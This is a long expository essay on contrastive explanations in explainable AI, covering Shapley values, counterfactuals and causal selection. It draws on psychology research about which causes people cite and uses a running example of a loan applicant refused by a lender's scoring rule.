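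The calculation needs a reference, meaning a case to compare with. It starts from the reference's record and replaces the values with Ana's, one feature at a time, noting how far each replacement moves the score. The size of a move can depend on which features have already changed, so the Shapley value is the average over every possible order. The values always add up to the whole gap between the two predictions. The order makes no difference with the lender's rule, since it simply adds its features up, and each feature's share is its weight times the difference in its value:

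| Feature | Points Ana loses against the average applicant | Points Ana loses against Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 6 | 0 |
| Income | 4 | 0 |
| Existing loans | 4 | 6 |
| Years at address | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

Missed payments are the largest item in one column and count for nothing in the other. Both columns are correct.

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) showed that several well-known attribution methods compute averages of such one-to-one comparisons over different sets of references. This explains why methods based on Shapley values can give different numbers for the same prediction. They argue that the explainee should choose the references deliberately. For example, if grading software gives a student a B+, it makes sense to compare her work with work that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the other students' work.

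One study tested this on data from the lending company Lending Club. Its model gave a borrower with a high income a default risk score of 0.28, which was too high for a lender that accepted 15% of applications. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and ratio of debt to income each contributed 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants only, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The second comparison is better for somebody asking about a rejection, since most of the applicants in the first group were rejected too. But the number of recently opened accounts contributed most in both comparisons (0.10 and 0.11), so changing the reference group added reasons without changing the main one.

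Averaging over many references can also hide large contributions that cancel out. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a tiny average contribution to one prediction, yet it was the largest contribution in over 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction compared with some hours and lowered it compared with others. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread before trusting the average, or grouping references that produce similar results.

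They also found a problem with how some methods fill in features treated as missing. They imagined a removal company whose model recommends men and ignores whether they can lift. The SHAP method, as originally defined, gave sex and lifting ability equal credit for one man's recommendation. It filled in the missing feature using people who shared the known one, and every good lifter in the data was a man, so knowing that somebody could lift revealed his sex. Anyone checking the model for discrimination would have wrongly concluded that lifting ability affected the recommendation. Filling in the values from a reference that ignores such correlations removes this error.

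*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) argues that even a comparison with all accepted applicants can mislead, because many of them are nothing like the person asking. A customer with a new account and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with homeowners who have banked there for decades. The paper instead compares the applicant with a set of counterfactuals, which in its tests were the 100 nearest cases with the other outcome. It also reports whether the applicant's value for each feature is above or below the average in that set. An attribution alone shows that Ana's years at her address lowered her score, but not whether she had too few or too many.

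Albini and colleagues' method did better than the alternatives on three public data sets, but on a measure they had devised themselves. The measure was meant to capture how well an attribution guides somebody towards a different outcome, which is what their method is for.

### Weighing the evidence for one class against another

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* treats a prediction as a hypothesis and asks how strongly the input supports it over a rival. Its measure is the weight of evidence:

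weight of evidence = log [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]

P(e | h) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the hypothesis h is true. The alternative, h′, can be a particular rival hypothesis or "not h". If a fever is twice as likely in people with flu as in people without it, a fever has a weight of log 2 in favour of flu.

The weight says nothing about how common flu is. That belongs to a separate term, the prior odds, and the final odds combine the two:

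log [P(h | e) / P(h′ | e)] = log [P(h) / P(h′)] + weight of evidence

Suppose that 30% of the applicants the lender refuses have three or more loans, compared with 10% of those it approves. Having that many loans then triples the odds of refusal. If the lender refuses one applicant for every three it approves, the odds rise from 1:3 to 1:1. Stating the starting odds separately from the effect of the loans is useful because people, including experts, tend to neglect the starting odds.

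The weights of several pieces of evidence add up, provided the program calculates each one given those before it. With many classes, the program can proceed in steps, as a doctor might first explain why an illness is viral rather than bacterial and then why it is flu rather than another virus. It eventually rules out every alternative, and the user doesn't have to name a foil.

But the measure is based on how often features and outcomes occur together. If refused applicants clustered in certain postcodes, a postcode would carry weight on its own even though the lender's rule ignores them. An explanation built from such weights can therefore tell Ana what refused applicants tend to look like, and Miller expected that kind of statistic to leave people unsatisfied.

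### Which differences are causes?

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, turned Lipton's Difference Condition into a formal definition using structural causal models. These are sets of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the others. Overriding a variable and recalculating shows what would have happened otherwise. Miller builds on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account, in which a set of facts is an actual cause of an event if changing those facts, while holding others as they were, would have prevented the event, and if the set contains no unnecessary facts.

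A contrastive cause is a pair of such sets, or parts of them. For "Why P rather than Q?", it must meet these conditions:

- The first half is at least part of a cause of P, and Q did not happen.
- The second half gives the same variables other values, which would be at least part of a cause of Q in some situation that the model allows.
- The halves have no value in common, and the pair includes as many differences as possible.

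The arthropod program labels an animal "bee" rather than "fly" because it has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. Having six legs is also a cause of the label "bee", but a contrastive explanation omits it because flies have six legs too.

Miller treats questions about two actual cases, such as Ana and Ben, separately. Both outcomes occurred, so nobody has to imagine a situation that would produce the second one. The answer can also be a difference between two models, which is what Ana needs if the lender approved her two years ago and has since changed its rule. An explanation is then a minimal set of contrastive causes that tells the explainee something she was unsure of.

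The strict definition requires that a cause contain nothing superfluous, which excludes Ana's loans. Twelve years at her address, a higher income or no missed payments would each have been enough for approval, but no change to her loans alone would have been. Her loans are therefore never a necessary part of a set of factors whose change would prevent the refusal. The only difference left between her and Ben is her five years at her address against his eight, but eight years would have raised her score only to 6. Miller also allows a looser definition that permits superfluous parts, and it correctly gives both differences, the loans and the years.

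Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, similarly define an answer to "why not another prediction?" as a set of features whose values could be changed so that the prediction changes, and from which no feature can be dropped. They call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it appears in no such set, and object that Shapley values can give irrelevant features more credit than relevant ones.

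One of their classifiers has three yes-or-no features. If the first is 1, it returns class 1 whatever the others are, and they matter only if the first is 0. Take the input (1, 0, 0). Only the first feature can change the prediction, yet against the average of all eight possible inputs the Shapley values come to about −0.04 for the first feature, −0.17 for the second and −0.29 for the third. Choosing a single reference need not help. Against (0, 0, 1), which belongs to class 3, the first feature gets −0.5 and the third −1.5. (These calculations treat class labels as quantities, which is questionable when the labels are only names.)

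The example is a good reason not to read a Shapley value as a measure of what would change a prediction. It doesn't contradict Merrick and Taly's proof that a feature which never affects the model gets zero, since the second and third features matter for other inputs. But Huang and Marques-Silva go further and call irrelevant features "absolutely unimportant for the prediction". Their definition depends only on which features change, not by how much, so Ana's three loans count as irrelevant to her refusal, even though with the loans cleared she would have needed one more year at her address instead of seven.

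### Why this word rather than that one?

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) discussed foils for classification tasks, where the foil is a class the model did not predict. It noted that researchers working on language seldom discussed contrastive explanations. A language model that produces text also chooses among alternatives, by scoring each word, or piece of a word, that might come next.

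The methods for loans and images also apply to language models if they explain the difference between two words' scores instead of a single score. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Much of the sentence makes a verb likely, which raises the scores of both "are" and "is". Subtracting one score from the other removes most of that shared effect. A natural reference is the same sentence with "key" instead of "keys", and the change in the score difference shows how much the plural contributed. With "were" as the foil instead of "is", the plural would not explain the choice of "are", because both verbs are plural.

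However, the vocabulary contains thousands of possible foils, and most questions about chatbots are about more than one word. Somebody who asks why a chatbot recommended one hotel rather than another is asking about a whole reply. The two possible replies might first differ at an unimportant word near the beginning, and explaining that word would not answer the question.

### Choosing among true explanations

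Each of these methods requires a foil or a reference, and software tends to set one without the user's input. The second most likely class is a convenient default, but the user may have expected a different class. Merrick and Taly would let the person receiving the explanation choose, which seems right, but Ana would need to know that she can.

Even after the foil is chosen, there can be many counterfactuals to choose from. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes five types, which fall into two families, necessary reasons and sufficient reasons. Necessary reasons are short and informative but may not exist, while sufficient reasons always exist but may be very numerous, especially when features can take many values. Both kinds are generally too hard to compute except in restricted settings. For example, no single feature has to change for Ana to get the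 loan, because each of the four stays the same in some approved version of her application, but there is a long list of changes that would be enough.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what those people can change. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that leaving this choice to decision makers gives them unchecked power. Their argument also covers the "principal reasons" that American lenders have long had to give, since these too pick out a few features. For example, a lender that would prefer Ana to borrow less elsewhere can tell her only about the combination that includes clearing her loans.

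Telling Ana everything could expose the lender's model. If she learns that either 17,500 more in income or seven more years at her address would have been enough, she can work out that the rule gives 10,000 of income the same weight as four years at her address. A few more counterfactuals would give her the rest of the formula. Barocas and colleagues describe this as a tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden.

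They also list assumptions that make these explanations look more useful than they are. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Ana cannot undo two missed payments, and she would have to wait seven years to add seven years at an address. Another is that changes in different features can be compared using the spread of the training data, as in the distance measure used by Wachter and colleagues. That spread may show how unusual a change is, but not how hard it would be for Ana.

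The other assumptions are that features matter only to the decision at hand, and that the model is stable over time, monotonic and limited to two outcomes. A monotonic model never reverses direction, so more income, for example, always helps. If the model isn't monotonic, an applicant told to earn 45,000 might earn 60,000 and be rejected. If the lender refits its model every year, following last year's advice may no longer lead to approval. If the lender also offers smaller loans or higher interest rates, "approval" covers several foils.

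Wachter and colleagues anticipated some of this. They offered their distance measure only as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each subject and task, and they mention how easily a feature can change as one thing to consider. But a lender that follows this advice must either guess what Ana can change or ask her about her life. This looks like an instance of the paradox that Barocas and colleagues find in how such explanations try to respect people's autonomy.

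Changing one feature may also change others. Suppose Ana could earn 60,000 only by moving to another city. Her years at her address would reset to zero, so she would score 6 and be refused again. The calculation that gave her 11 points held everything else constant.

Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes. If the lender has wrongly recorded one of Ana's payments as missed, correcting the entry changes nothing else about her. This defence is good when people want to contest a decision but weaker when they want to plan. Wachter and colleagues accept that a doctor deciding how to move a patient out of a risk group might need a causal model.

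*Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) defines counterfactual explanations using a causal model. Each explanation gives the old and new values of what changes and states what stays fixed. One example cites a value of 75,000 rather than 85,000, on condition that another variable remains at 2,500. If the features don't influence one another, the competing notions of counterfactual dependence are the same, and the simpler approach works just as well. But if they do, someone must know how, and a lender's records will rarely show whether a raise would require Ana to move.

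A correct counterfactual may not answer the question a person is asking. "With an income of 60,000, we would have approved you" is true of the lender's rule and might help Ana plan. But it doesn't explain why the lender approved Ben and refused her, because Ben has the same income.

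## How many causes should an explanation name, and which?

A foil shortens the list of causes but seldom cuts it to one. Ana differs from the average applicant on all four features and from Ben on two, so someone still has to decide which causes to include in her letter. People make such choices all the time, and psychologists and philosophers have tried to identify the rules they use. Software mostly keeps the features to which it assigns the largest numbers, and these may not be the ones a person would choose.

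### Why explanations leave causes out

The psychologist Denis Hilton drew the causal chain behind a story a few paragraphs long. In the story, a Mr Jones drives home, goes through a yellow light and dies when a truck hits his car. The truck's driver is a teenager who has taken drugs. Miller reports that the chain contained more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident. Someone who asks why Mr Jones died doesn't want to hear all 30 causes, and few people could keep them in mind.

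Ana's case is easier because the lender could list all four of her features in a letter. The question is whether she would understand the refusal better if the lender left some out. With hundreds of features, it would have to choose which to include.

Hilton distinguishes two ways that people leave a cause out of an explanation. In *discounting*, they decide that something probably wasn't a cause after learning something that supports another cause. In *backgrounding*, they accept that it was a cause but don't mention it, for instance because the foil shares it. An analyst who suspects a data-entry error and then finds that Ana missed two payments will discount the error. If he then compares her with Ben, he will background the missed payments because they took 12 points off both scores.

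A program with access to the lender's whole rule has no causes to discount, so any cause it omits is a real one left in the background. Ana can't tell this from the letter, and if it mentions only her missed payments, she may well conclude that her loans didn't count.

### The rules people follow

The foil does much of the selecting, and people also have a well-known taste for unusual causes. Miller lists several further rules.

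One criterion for choosing which causes to cite is necessity. Lipton imagines beetles that grow longer wings at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. People should prefer to cite the temperature, because the wings would have stayed short without it, whereas either mutation would have been enough at that temperature. James Woodward argues that people also value sufficiency, meaning that a cause brings about the effect without help. A third mutation that lengthened wings at any temperature would make a better explanation than a temperature and a mutation together. Another criterion is robustness, meaning that the effect would still have followed had other conditions been somewhat different.

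None of Ana's four values is enough by itself to get an otherwise average applicant refused. With her two missed payments, such an applicant would score 12 and get the loan. Adding either Ana's income or her three loans would lower the score to 8, and the applicant would be refused. No other pair of her values would lead to a refusal. So there is a case for giving Ana two reasons, including the missed payments. "Because you missed two payments" would be a poor explanation on its own, even though it names the largest item.

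People also favour deliberate acts. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues told participants about a Mr Bianchi, who came home late to find his wife dying. He had stopped at a bar, and three things outside his control had also delayed him. When asked which event they would undo, participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. Hilton and colleagues varied how ice had formed on a road where an accident happened. Participants rated the explanation best if somebody had sprayed water on the road on purpose, next best if somebody had spilled it by accident, and worst if it came from a storm.

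The evidence that people prefer recent causes is weaker. In one experiment Miller cites, people playing a teacher chose easier exam questions when they thought the students had already studied. He takes this to show that people can more easily imagine later events happening differently. But Hilton and colleagues found little preference for the later of two events of the same kind.

Several of these experiments asked people what they would undo, which isn't quite the same as asking what they would tell somebody else. Applying the rules also requires information that a model may lack. Ana presumably chose to take out three loans and didn't choose to earn 40,000, but the lender's rule treats both simply as numbers. It also counts missed payments without recording their dates. Miller suggests labelling the features that record intentional events and giving them priority. That might make explanations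 more intuitive, but Ana might also read her letter as a reprimand.

### Do people want only one or two causes?

In *Human-friendly Explanations*, Molnar says that people prefer explanations with "only 1 or 2 causes", and he advises giving one to three reasons. His evidence is television news, where reporters attribute a lost match to a weak defence. But journalists choose those explanations, and viewers might prefer to hear more causes.

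The usual experimental support comes from Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall. They told participants about Cheryl, who had gained weight, felt tired and had an upset stomach. Pregnancy would explain all three, and so would a combination of having stopped exercising, mononucleosis and a stomach virus. Participants preferred pregnancy as the explanation.

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, pointed out that the participants in Read and Marcus-Newhall's study may just have been judging probability. If the four conditions are about equally common, having three of them at once is much less likely than having the fourth. The study's data fit this interpretation. In every story, the product of the probabilities people gave the three separate causes was lower than the probability they gave the single cause.

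To separate simplicity from probability, Lombrozo invented diseases on a planet called Zorg. An alien has sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, and two others each cause one of them. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

She then told 144 other students how many of 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the single disease, while 250 and 220 had the other two. If those two strike independently, about 73 aliens should have both, so the pair is more likely than the single disease. Yet 61% of students still chose the single disease, and 39% did even when the pair was ten times as likely. The choices looked as if students had started out believing the simple explanation was about four times as likely as the complex one, then adjusted correctly for the figures. Most could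 do the arithmetic, since 69% solved a separate problem that needed the same multiplication.

Choosing the simple explanation also seems to have distorted what people remembered. In a third experiment, students saw the aliens on screen and judged for themselves how common each disease was. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely, those who still chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while those who chose the pair estimated it at 8%. The true figure was about 7%. Lombrozo then told a fourth group of people that about 73 aliens had both diseases, and only 17% of them chose the single disease. People apparently rely on simplicity when they don't know the probability, and most stop doing so when they are given the number.

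These are good experiments, but they don't show how many reasons a lender should give. Lombrozo's students didn't know what was wrong with the alien and were choosing between rival hypotheses. The lender knows exactly what lowered Ana's score. If it tells her only "You missed two payments" instead of listing all four features, it is leaving out parts of the same theory rather than offering a simpler one. Hilton calls this backgrounding, and distinguishes it from discounting, which is what the experiments are about.

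Even when people choose between hypotheses, their preference for simplicity varies. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults read one simple and one complex explanation. They favoured the simple one most strongly when there were two separate effects to explain, as on Zorg. The preference was modest when a single effect could come from one cause or from two acting together, and under a third causal structure they favoured the complex explanation. Ana's refusal is a single effect of causes acting together, so it most resembles the modest case. *Opponent uses of simplicity and complexity in causal explanation* (2017) found a stronger preference for simplicity in deterministic settings than in probabilistic ones, and in physical systems than in social ones. A lender's rule is deterministic, but an applicant may well think of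 a refusal as a social event, so it is hard to say whether Ana's preference for simplicity would be stronger or weaker.

Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues studied real explanations, including some from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and found that people preferred the more complex ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected (Improbable Research, *People’s preferences for complex explanations (new study)*, 2017). In a controlled follow-up, people preferred two causal mechanisms together to either one alone (Psychonomic Society, *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*). The follow-up seems closer to Ana's situation than Zorg does, because both mechanisms could be part of the answer.

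Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, try to reconcile the two sets of results by proposing that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. If so, the right number of reasons depends partly on how complicated Ana thinks a credit decision is. But *Inside Ockham's Razor* notes that the studies in which people preferred complexity typically used different tasks and materials, so the two groups of studies may not measure the same preference.

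A better argument for brevity is the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken the influence of relevant ones. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student named David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Participants who also got irrelevant facts about him predicted higher grades for the 3-hour David, and lower grades for the 31-hour David, than people who knew only his hours. In a later study, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the facts had been picked at random from David's history, and the effect disappeared for them. People seem to assume that if someone tells them a fact, it must be relevant.

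If this carries over to explanations, telling Ana that she lost one point for her years at her address could make her missed payments seem less serious than they were. It may not, because Tetlock's participants were making predictions, and Ana's years at her address are a minor cause rather than an irrelevant one.

### How software shortens the list

Molnar thinks that LIME, a method by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, does a good job of keeping explanations short. It makes many altered copies of a case, for example by deleting random words from a film review, and runs the model on each. Then it fits a surrogate *g*, a weighted sum of a few features, by minimizing

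Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the model's output for an altered copy z, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. The surrogate may use at most K features, and the explanation consists of those features and their weights in the surrogate.

LIME limits an explanation to K features, but the user sets K, so the explanation may not be short. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) highlighted the ten highest-scoring words in each review, well above the one to three reasons Molnar recommends.

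Ribeiro and colleagues later proposed *anchors*, which select causes by sufficiency. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction, whatever the other features are. The program requires a minimum success rate, such as 95%, and chooses the set that covers the most cases from those that reach it. An anchor for Ana's refusal would be an income of 40,000 or less, at least two missed payments and at most five years at an address. It leaves out her loans because nobody who meets these three conditions can score above 9, whatever loans they have.

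Ranking Ana's features by the size of their contributions gives a different answer. Missed payments account for 6 of the 15 points that separate her from the average applicant, or 40%. Income and loans tie for second place at 4 points each, so adding one brings the total to 67% and adding both brings it to 93%. A program limited to two reasons would have to break the tie, perhaps by column order. Her years at her address come last, with one point. So the anchor includes the smallest contribution and leaves out one of the two in second place.

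Such percentages make sense only when every feature moves the score in the same direction. Ben scored 6 points below the average applicant. His missed payments lowered his score by 6 points and his income lowered it by 4, while having no loans and his years at his address each raised it by 2. By the same arithmetic, his missed payments alone explain 100% of the gap, and adding his income brings the total to 167%.

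### Is size the rule people use?

Miller's list of rules doesn't include ranking causes by the size of their effect, and often there is no size to rank. If an accident needed both the ice and the speeding car, removing either would have prevented it, so neither made more of a difference. Additive scores like the lender's are a special case because each factor adds a separate amount to the total.

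The closest thing to a direct test concerns judgements of responsibility, which Miller connects with the choice of causes. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern define a cause's responsibility for an event as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing the cause would have prevented the event. Ana's income, missed payments and years at her address each have a responsibility of 1, and her loans have ½, because clearing them would have prevented the refusal only with one other change. Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado had teams count triangles in a picture and then rate how responsible each player was for the result. A modified version of Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the ratings better than a rule based on how far off each player's count was. This is evidence against ranking causes by size, but people may explain a refusal differently from how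 they assign responsibility in a game.

Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2024), in *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG*, set out to follow Miller but select causes by the size of their effect. Their system removes one kind of object at a time from a street scene, records how the classifier's confidence changes, and has a language model turn the results into an answer. They write that abnormal causes correspond to "deviant or higher feature importance values", but a large effect doesn't make a cause unusual. In their example, the classifier is 52% confident that a picture shows a parking lot. Removing the cars lowers this to 17%, so cars get the top importance score of 10, even though they are ordinary in a parking lot.

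Their scale also hides some large effects. It gives 0 to the feature whose removal raises confidence most, and the top score to the one whose removal lowers it most. Removing the driveways raised confidence from 52% to 76%, a bigger change than removing anything except the cars. Yet the driveways scored 0, below the fence, which scored 4 even though removing it changed nothing. A reader who saw only the high scores wouldn't learn that the driveways counted strongly against "parking lot".

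### Several short answers to the same question

Molnar calls the fact that different causes can explain the same event the "Rashomon effect", after the Japanese film in which characters give contradictory accounts of a samurai's death. He notes that machine-learning models can often make a good prediction from different features, so the prediction has more than one selective explanation. For example, if people with many missed payments also tend to have many existing loans, a lender that refitted its rule to a new sample of past loans might move some weight from missed payments to existing loans. The main reason for Ana's refusal would then change, even though her record and the decision stayed the same.

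Explanations of a single model can also disagree, and one simple measure of this is how many of their top reasons match. Compared with the average applicant, Ana's top reason is missed payments, with income and loans tied for second. Compared with Ben, her top two are loans and years at her address. If each list is cut to two reasons, they share one or none, depending on how the program breaks the tie. A reader with both full tables of points could see how they fit together, but the shortened lists look like contradictory accounts of the same refusal.

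Selection doesn't always have this effect. In the Lending Club example, the same feature ranked first with both reference groups, so a one-reason explanation would have been the same. But in Huang and Marques-Silva's classifier, the top reason would depend on whether a program ranked features by Shapley value or looked for changes that alter the prediction.

### What omissions cost

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two ways an explanation can fall short. It can be unsound, meaning some of its claims about the system are false, or incomplete, meaning it leaves out parts of the system. Telling Ana only about her missed payments would be sound but incomplete. LIME's explanations are usually somewhat unsound and incomplete, because LIME replaces the model with a simpler one and drops features.

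They tested the difference on 17 people without a background in computer science. Each listened to as many as eight songs chosen by a music recommender, read explanations on paper, and said why they thought the system had picked each song. The recommender found 15 listeners with similar taste among 200,000 and then used 100 decision trees to predict which songs the participant would like. The soundest explanations showed some of those trees, and the least sound replaced them with a one-question tree fitted to imitate them. The more complete explanations showed more of the similar listeners, and the most complete included a diagram of the whole process. (Miller's summary says that the researchers made the recommender itself less accurate, but they changed only the explanations.)

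Three of the four highest scores for understanding the system came from people whose explanations were both sound and complete. Most people who got the middle version, with medium soundness and completeness, had some of the lowest scores, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected that version to work best. People with the most complete explanations named 5.5 features correctly on average and 4.6 wrongly, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for the others. High soundness without completeness worked badly, with readers poring over the complicated trees and neglecting the rest. The two groups with the soundest explanations expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others (7.0 times per person against 3.3).

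The least sound version gave a single reason for each song, much as Molnar advises. The participants who got it thought the explanations were well worth their time, but the three people who trusted the explanations least were also in this group. One participant couldn't understand why the system only ever used loudness. A single reason for each decision may satisfy someone who sees one decision but look suspicious to someone who sees eight.

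With only four or five people per version, the averages could easily have come out differently. The study was also about understanding a system well enough to correct it, and Molnar himself recommends a complete list for that kind of purpose.

### Letting people choose the reasons

Lai and colleagues wanted to select the reasons that the person receiving an explanation would consider relevant. They trained a model to judge whether film reviews were positive, using only 200 examples so that it would make mistakes. Its accuracy was 85.2%. LIME then picked out the ten words with the largest scores. A second, much simpler model learned from people's answers which words they considered relevant, and the display greyed out the rest.

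In the first study, some of the 118 participants supplied these answers, either by listing important words in ten sample reviews or by agreeing or disagreeing with the words LIME had highlighted. They then judged 20 new reviews with the model's help. The selective explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy. Listing words was a poor way to collect preferences, because people listed only 11.1 different words on average, mostly positive ones, and the system trained on these short lists sometimes greyed out "best". People who reacted to highlighted words approved 51.9 on average.

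The second study, with 161 new participants, used the majority opinion of the people who had reacted to highlighted words. When each participant got a random set of reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%, and the share of wrong predictions that participants accepted fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. There was again no significant gain on the first study's fixed set of reviews, and the trend was slightly negative. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the fixed set, where mistakes clustered on two reviews.

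The study was also designed so that half of the model's predictions were wrong. If only 15% had been wrong, as in the model's test, and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have risen by about 3 percentage points instead of 7.

The gain may not have come from a better understanding of the model. Where the model was wrong, greying out words raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. The display may have helped because it looked more like a person's reading of the review and less like the model's. The words it greyed out most often included "this", "is" and "movie". If the model was relying on "this" to judge a review, that is a defect an engineer would want to see first. Lai and colleagues allow for this by varying the selection with the purpose. They would show an engineer the features a model shouldn't be using, and a refused applicant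 the ones she can most easily change.

The researchers greyed the words out instead of deleting them so that people could still see what the model had used. Participants with selective explanations rated their own understanding of the model higher, but the study didn't test it.

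## When do people single out the unusual cause?

Lawyers described people's preference for unusual causes before psychologists measured it. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré asked how courts and ordinary people separate the cause of an event from the other conditions it required. They concluded that people single out either deliberate human acts or departures from the normal course of events. A forest fire started by a dropped match also needs oxygen, but people call the match the cause because oxygen is always there.

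Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a similar idea with the story of Mr Jones's fatal drive home. In one version he left work at his usual time but took an unusual route. In the other he took his usual route but left early. Participants imagined how his family would finish a sentence beginning "If only". They tended to change whichever detail was unusual in the version they had read, either the route or the departure time.

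In 1986 Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski developed these observations into a theory of explanation called the abnormal conditions model. It holds that an explainer picks a condition that was necessary for the event and that both parties would consider abnormal. Miller illustrates the model with the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. "Because of faulty seals" is a better explanation than "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere", since every shuttle launches through oxygen and most have sound seals. The explosion needed both the oxygen and the faulty seals, and later experiments showed that it matters a good deal whether an event needs both causes.

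### Rare events and broken rules

Faulty seals are abnormal in two ways, because few shuttles have them and no shuttle should. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, distinguish statistical norms, which rare events violate, from prescriptive norms, which events violate when they depart from how things are supposed to be.

Rarity alone can make an event seem more like a cause. In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) told 999 people about a casino game in which Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar only if the first is green and the second is blue. Joe draws both and wins. Participants saw pictures showing how many balls in each box had the winning colour, and rated how strongly they agreed that drawing the green ball caused Joe to win. On average, they agreed more when green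 balls were rarer. Joe broke no rule by drawing a green ball, so blame can't explain this result.

Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser studied broken rules with a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors may not, but both usually do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, none are left, and the receptionist can't write down an important message. Participants tended to say that the professor had caused the problem. In a later version that allowed professors to take pens too, participants were less inclined to call the professor the cause, even though professors took pens just as often.

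Another version put the two kinds of norm in conflict. Professors always took pens although they weren't allowed to, and assistants never did although they were. The assistant's act was now the rare one, but people still tended to pick the professor as the cause. In a different study, people who disagreed morally about abortion and euthanasia also disagreed about what the people involved had caused.

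Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann object that such experiments may not measure causal judgement. Someone who hears "Did Professor Smith cause the problem?" may take it to mean "Is Professor Smith accountable for it?", which depends on the rules. The pens story can't distinguish between these two readings, because the person who broke the rule is also the natural person to blame. A better test needs a case in which people would answer the two questions differently.

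### When people prefer the normal cause

Icard and colleagues found such a case by changing how the causes combine. The pens story has a *conjunctive* structure, in which the outcome needs all of several causes. In a *disjunctive* structure, any one of the causes is enough. In one of their stories, Billy and Suzy enter a room with a motion detector at the same time. Suzy is always supposed to be there, but Billy is supposed to be there only in some versions. The detector also varies: in some versions it goes off only when it senses more than one person, and in others it goes off when it senses anyone.

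They used four such stories in their first experiment, with 426 people in the final sample. A second experiment, with 370 people, replaced broken rules with rare events. In one of its stories a professor gets new computers if two committees approve (or, in the disjunctive version, if either does), and one of the committees approves either almost every application or almost none. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy, or the committee's approval, had caused the outcome:

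| What participants rated | Outcome needs both causes | Either cause is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Act that breaks a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Act that breaks no rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Rare event | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Common event | 4.58 | 4.67 |

People gave abnormal causes higher ratings in the conjunctive stories and lower ratings in the disjunctive ones. Icard and colleagues call these effects abnormal inflation and abnormal deflation.

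The deflation is hard to explain by blame, because Billy is more blameworthy when he breaks a rule, yet people considered him less of a cause. This is a good reply to Samland and Waldmann, but it doesn't show that blame has no influence. Icard and colleagues allow that several processes may be involved. In their conjunctive stories, breaking a rule raised causal ratings least in the one story that ended well, and they suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a good result.

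### A measure of causal strength

To predict both effects, Icard and colleagues proposed this measure:

strength = P(cause absent) × necessity + P(cause present) × sufficiency

Necessity is the probability that the outcome would have failed to occur without the cause, with everything else as it actually was. Sufficiency is the probability that the outcome would occur with the cause in place, with everything else free to vary. The reasoning behind the formula is that people judge a cause by imagining other ways things could have gone, and that normal possibilities come to mind more easily. If a cause is rare, people mostly imagine its absence and ask whether the outcome would still have happened. If it is common, they mostly imagine its presence and ask whether it would have been enough. (The probabilities in the formula stand for how readily people imagine each possibility, so a broken rule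 can lower them too.)

If two independent causes form a conjunctive structure, each has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency equal to the probability of the other. If they form a disjunctive structure and both occurred, each has a necessity of 0, because the other would have produced the outcome anyway, and a sufficiency of 1. In this second case, the strength of each cause equals its own probability.

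Suppose a second lender refuses Dan, who failed its address check and has no account with the bank. Of its applicants, 2% fail the check and 60% have no account, and the two problems are independent. If the lender refuses only people with both problems, the failed check has a strength of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.992, and the missing account has a strength of 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.412. If it refuses anyone with either problem, the strengths are 0.02 and 0.60. Dan's record and the decision are the same in both cases, but the failed check has the higher strength under the first rule and the missing account has the higher strength under the second.

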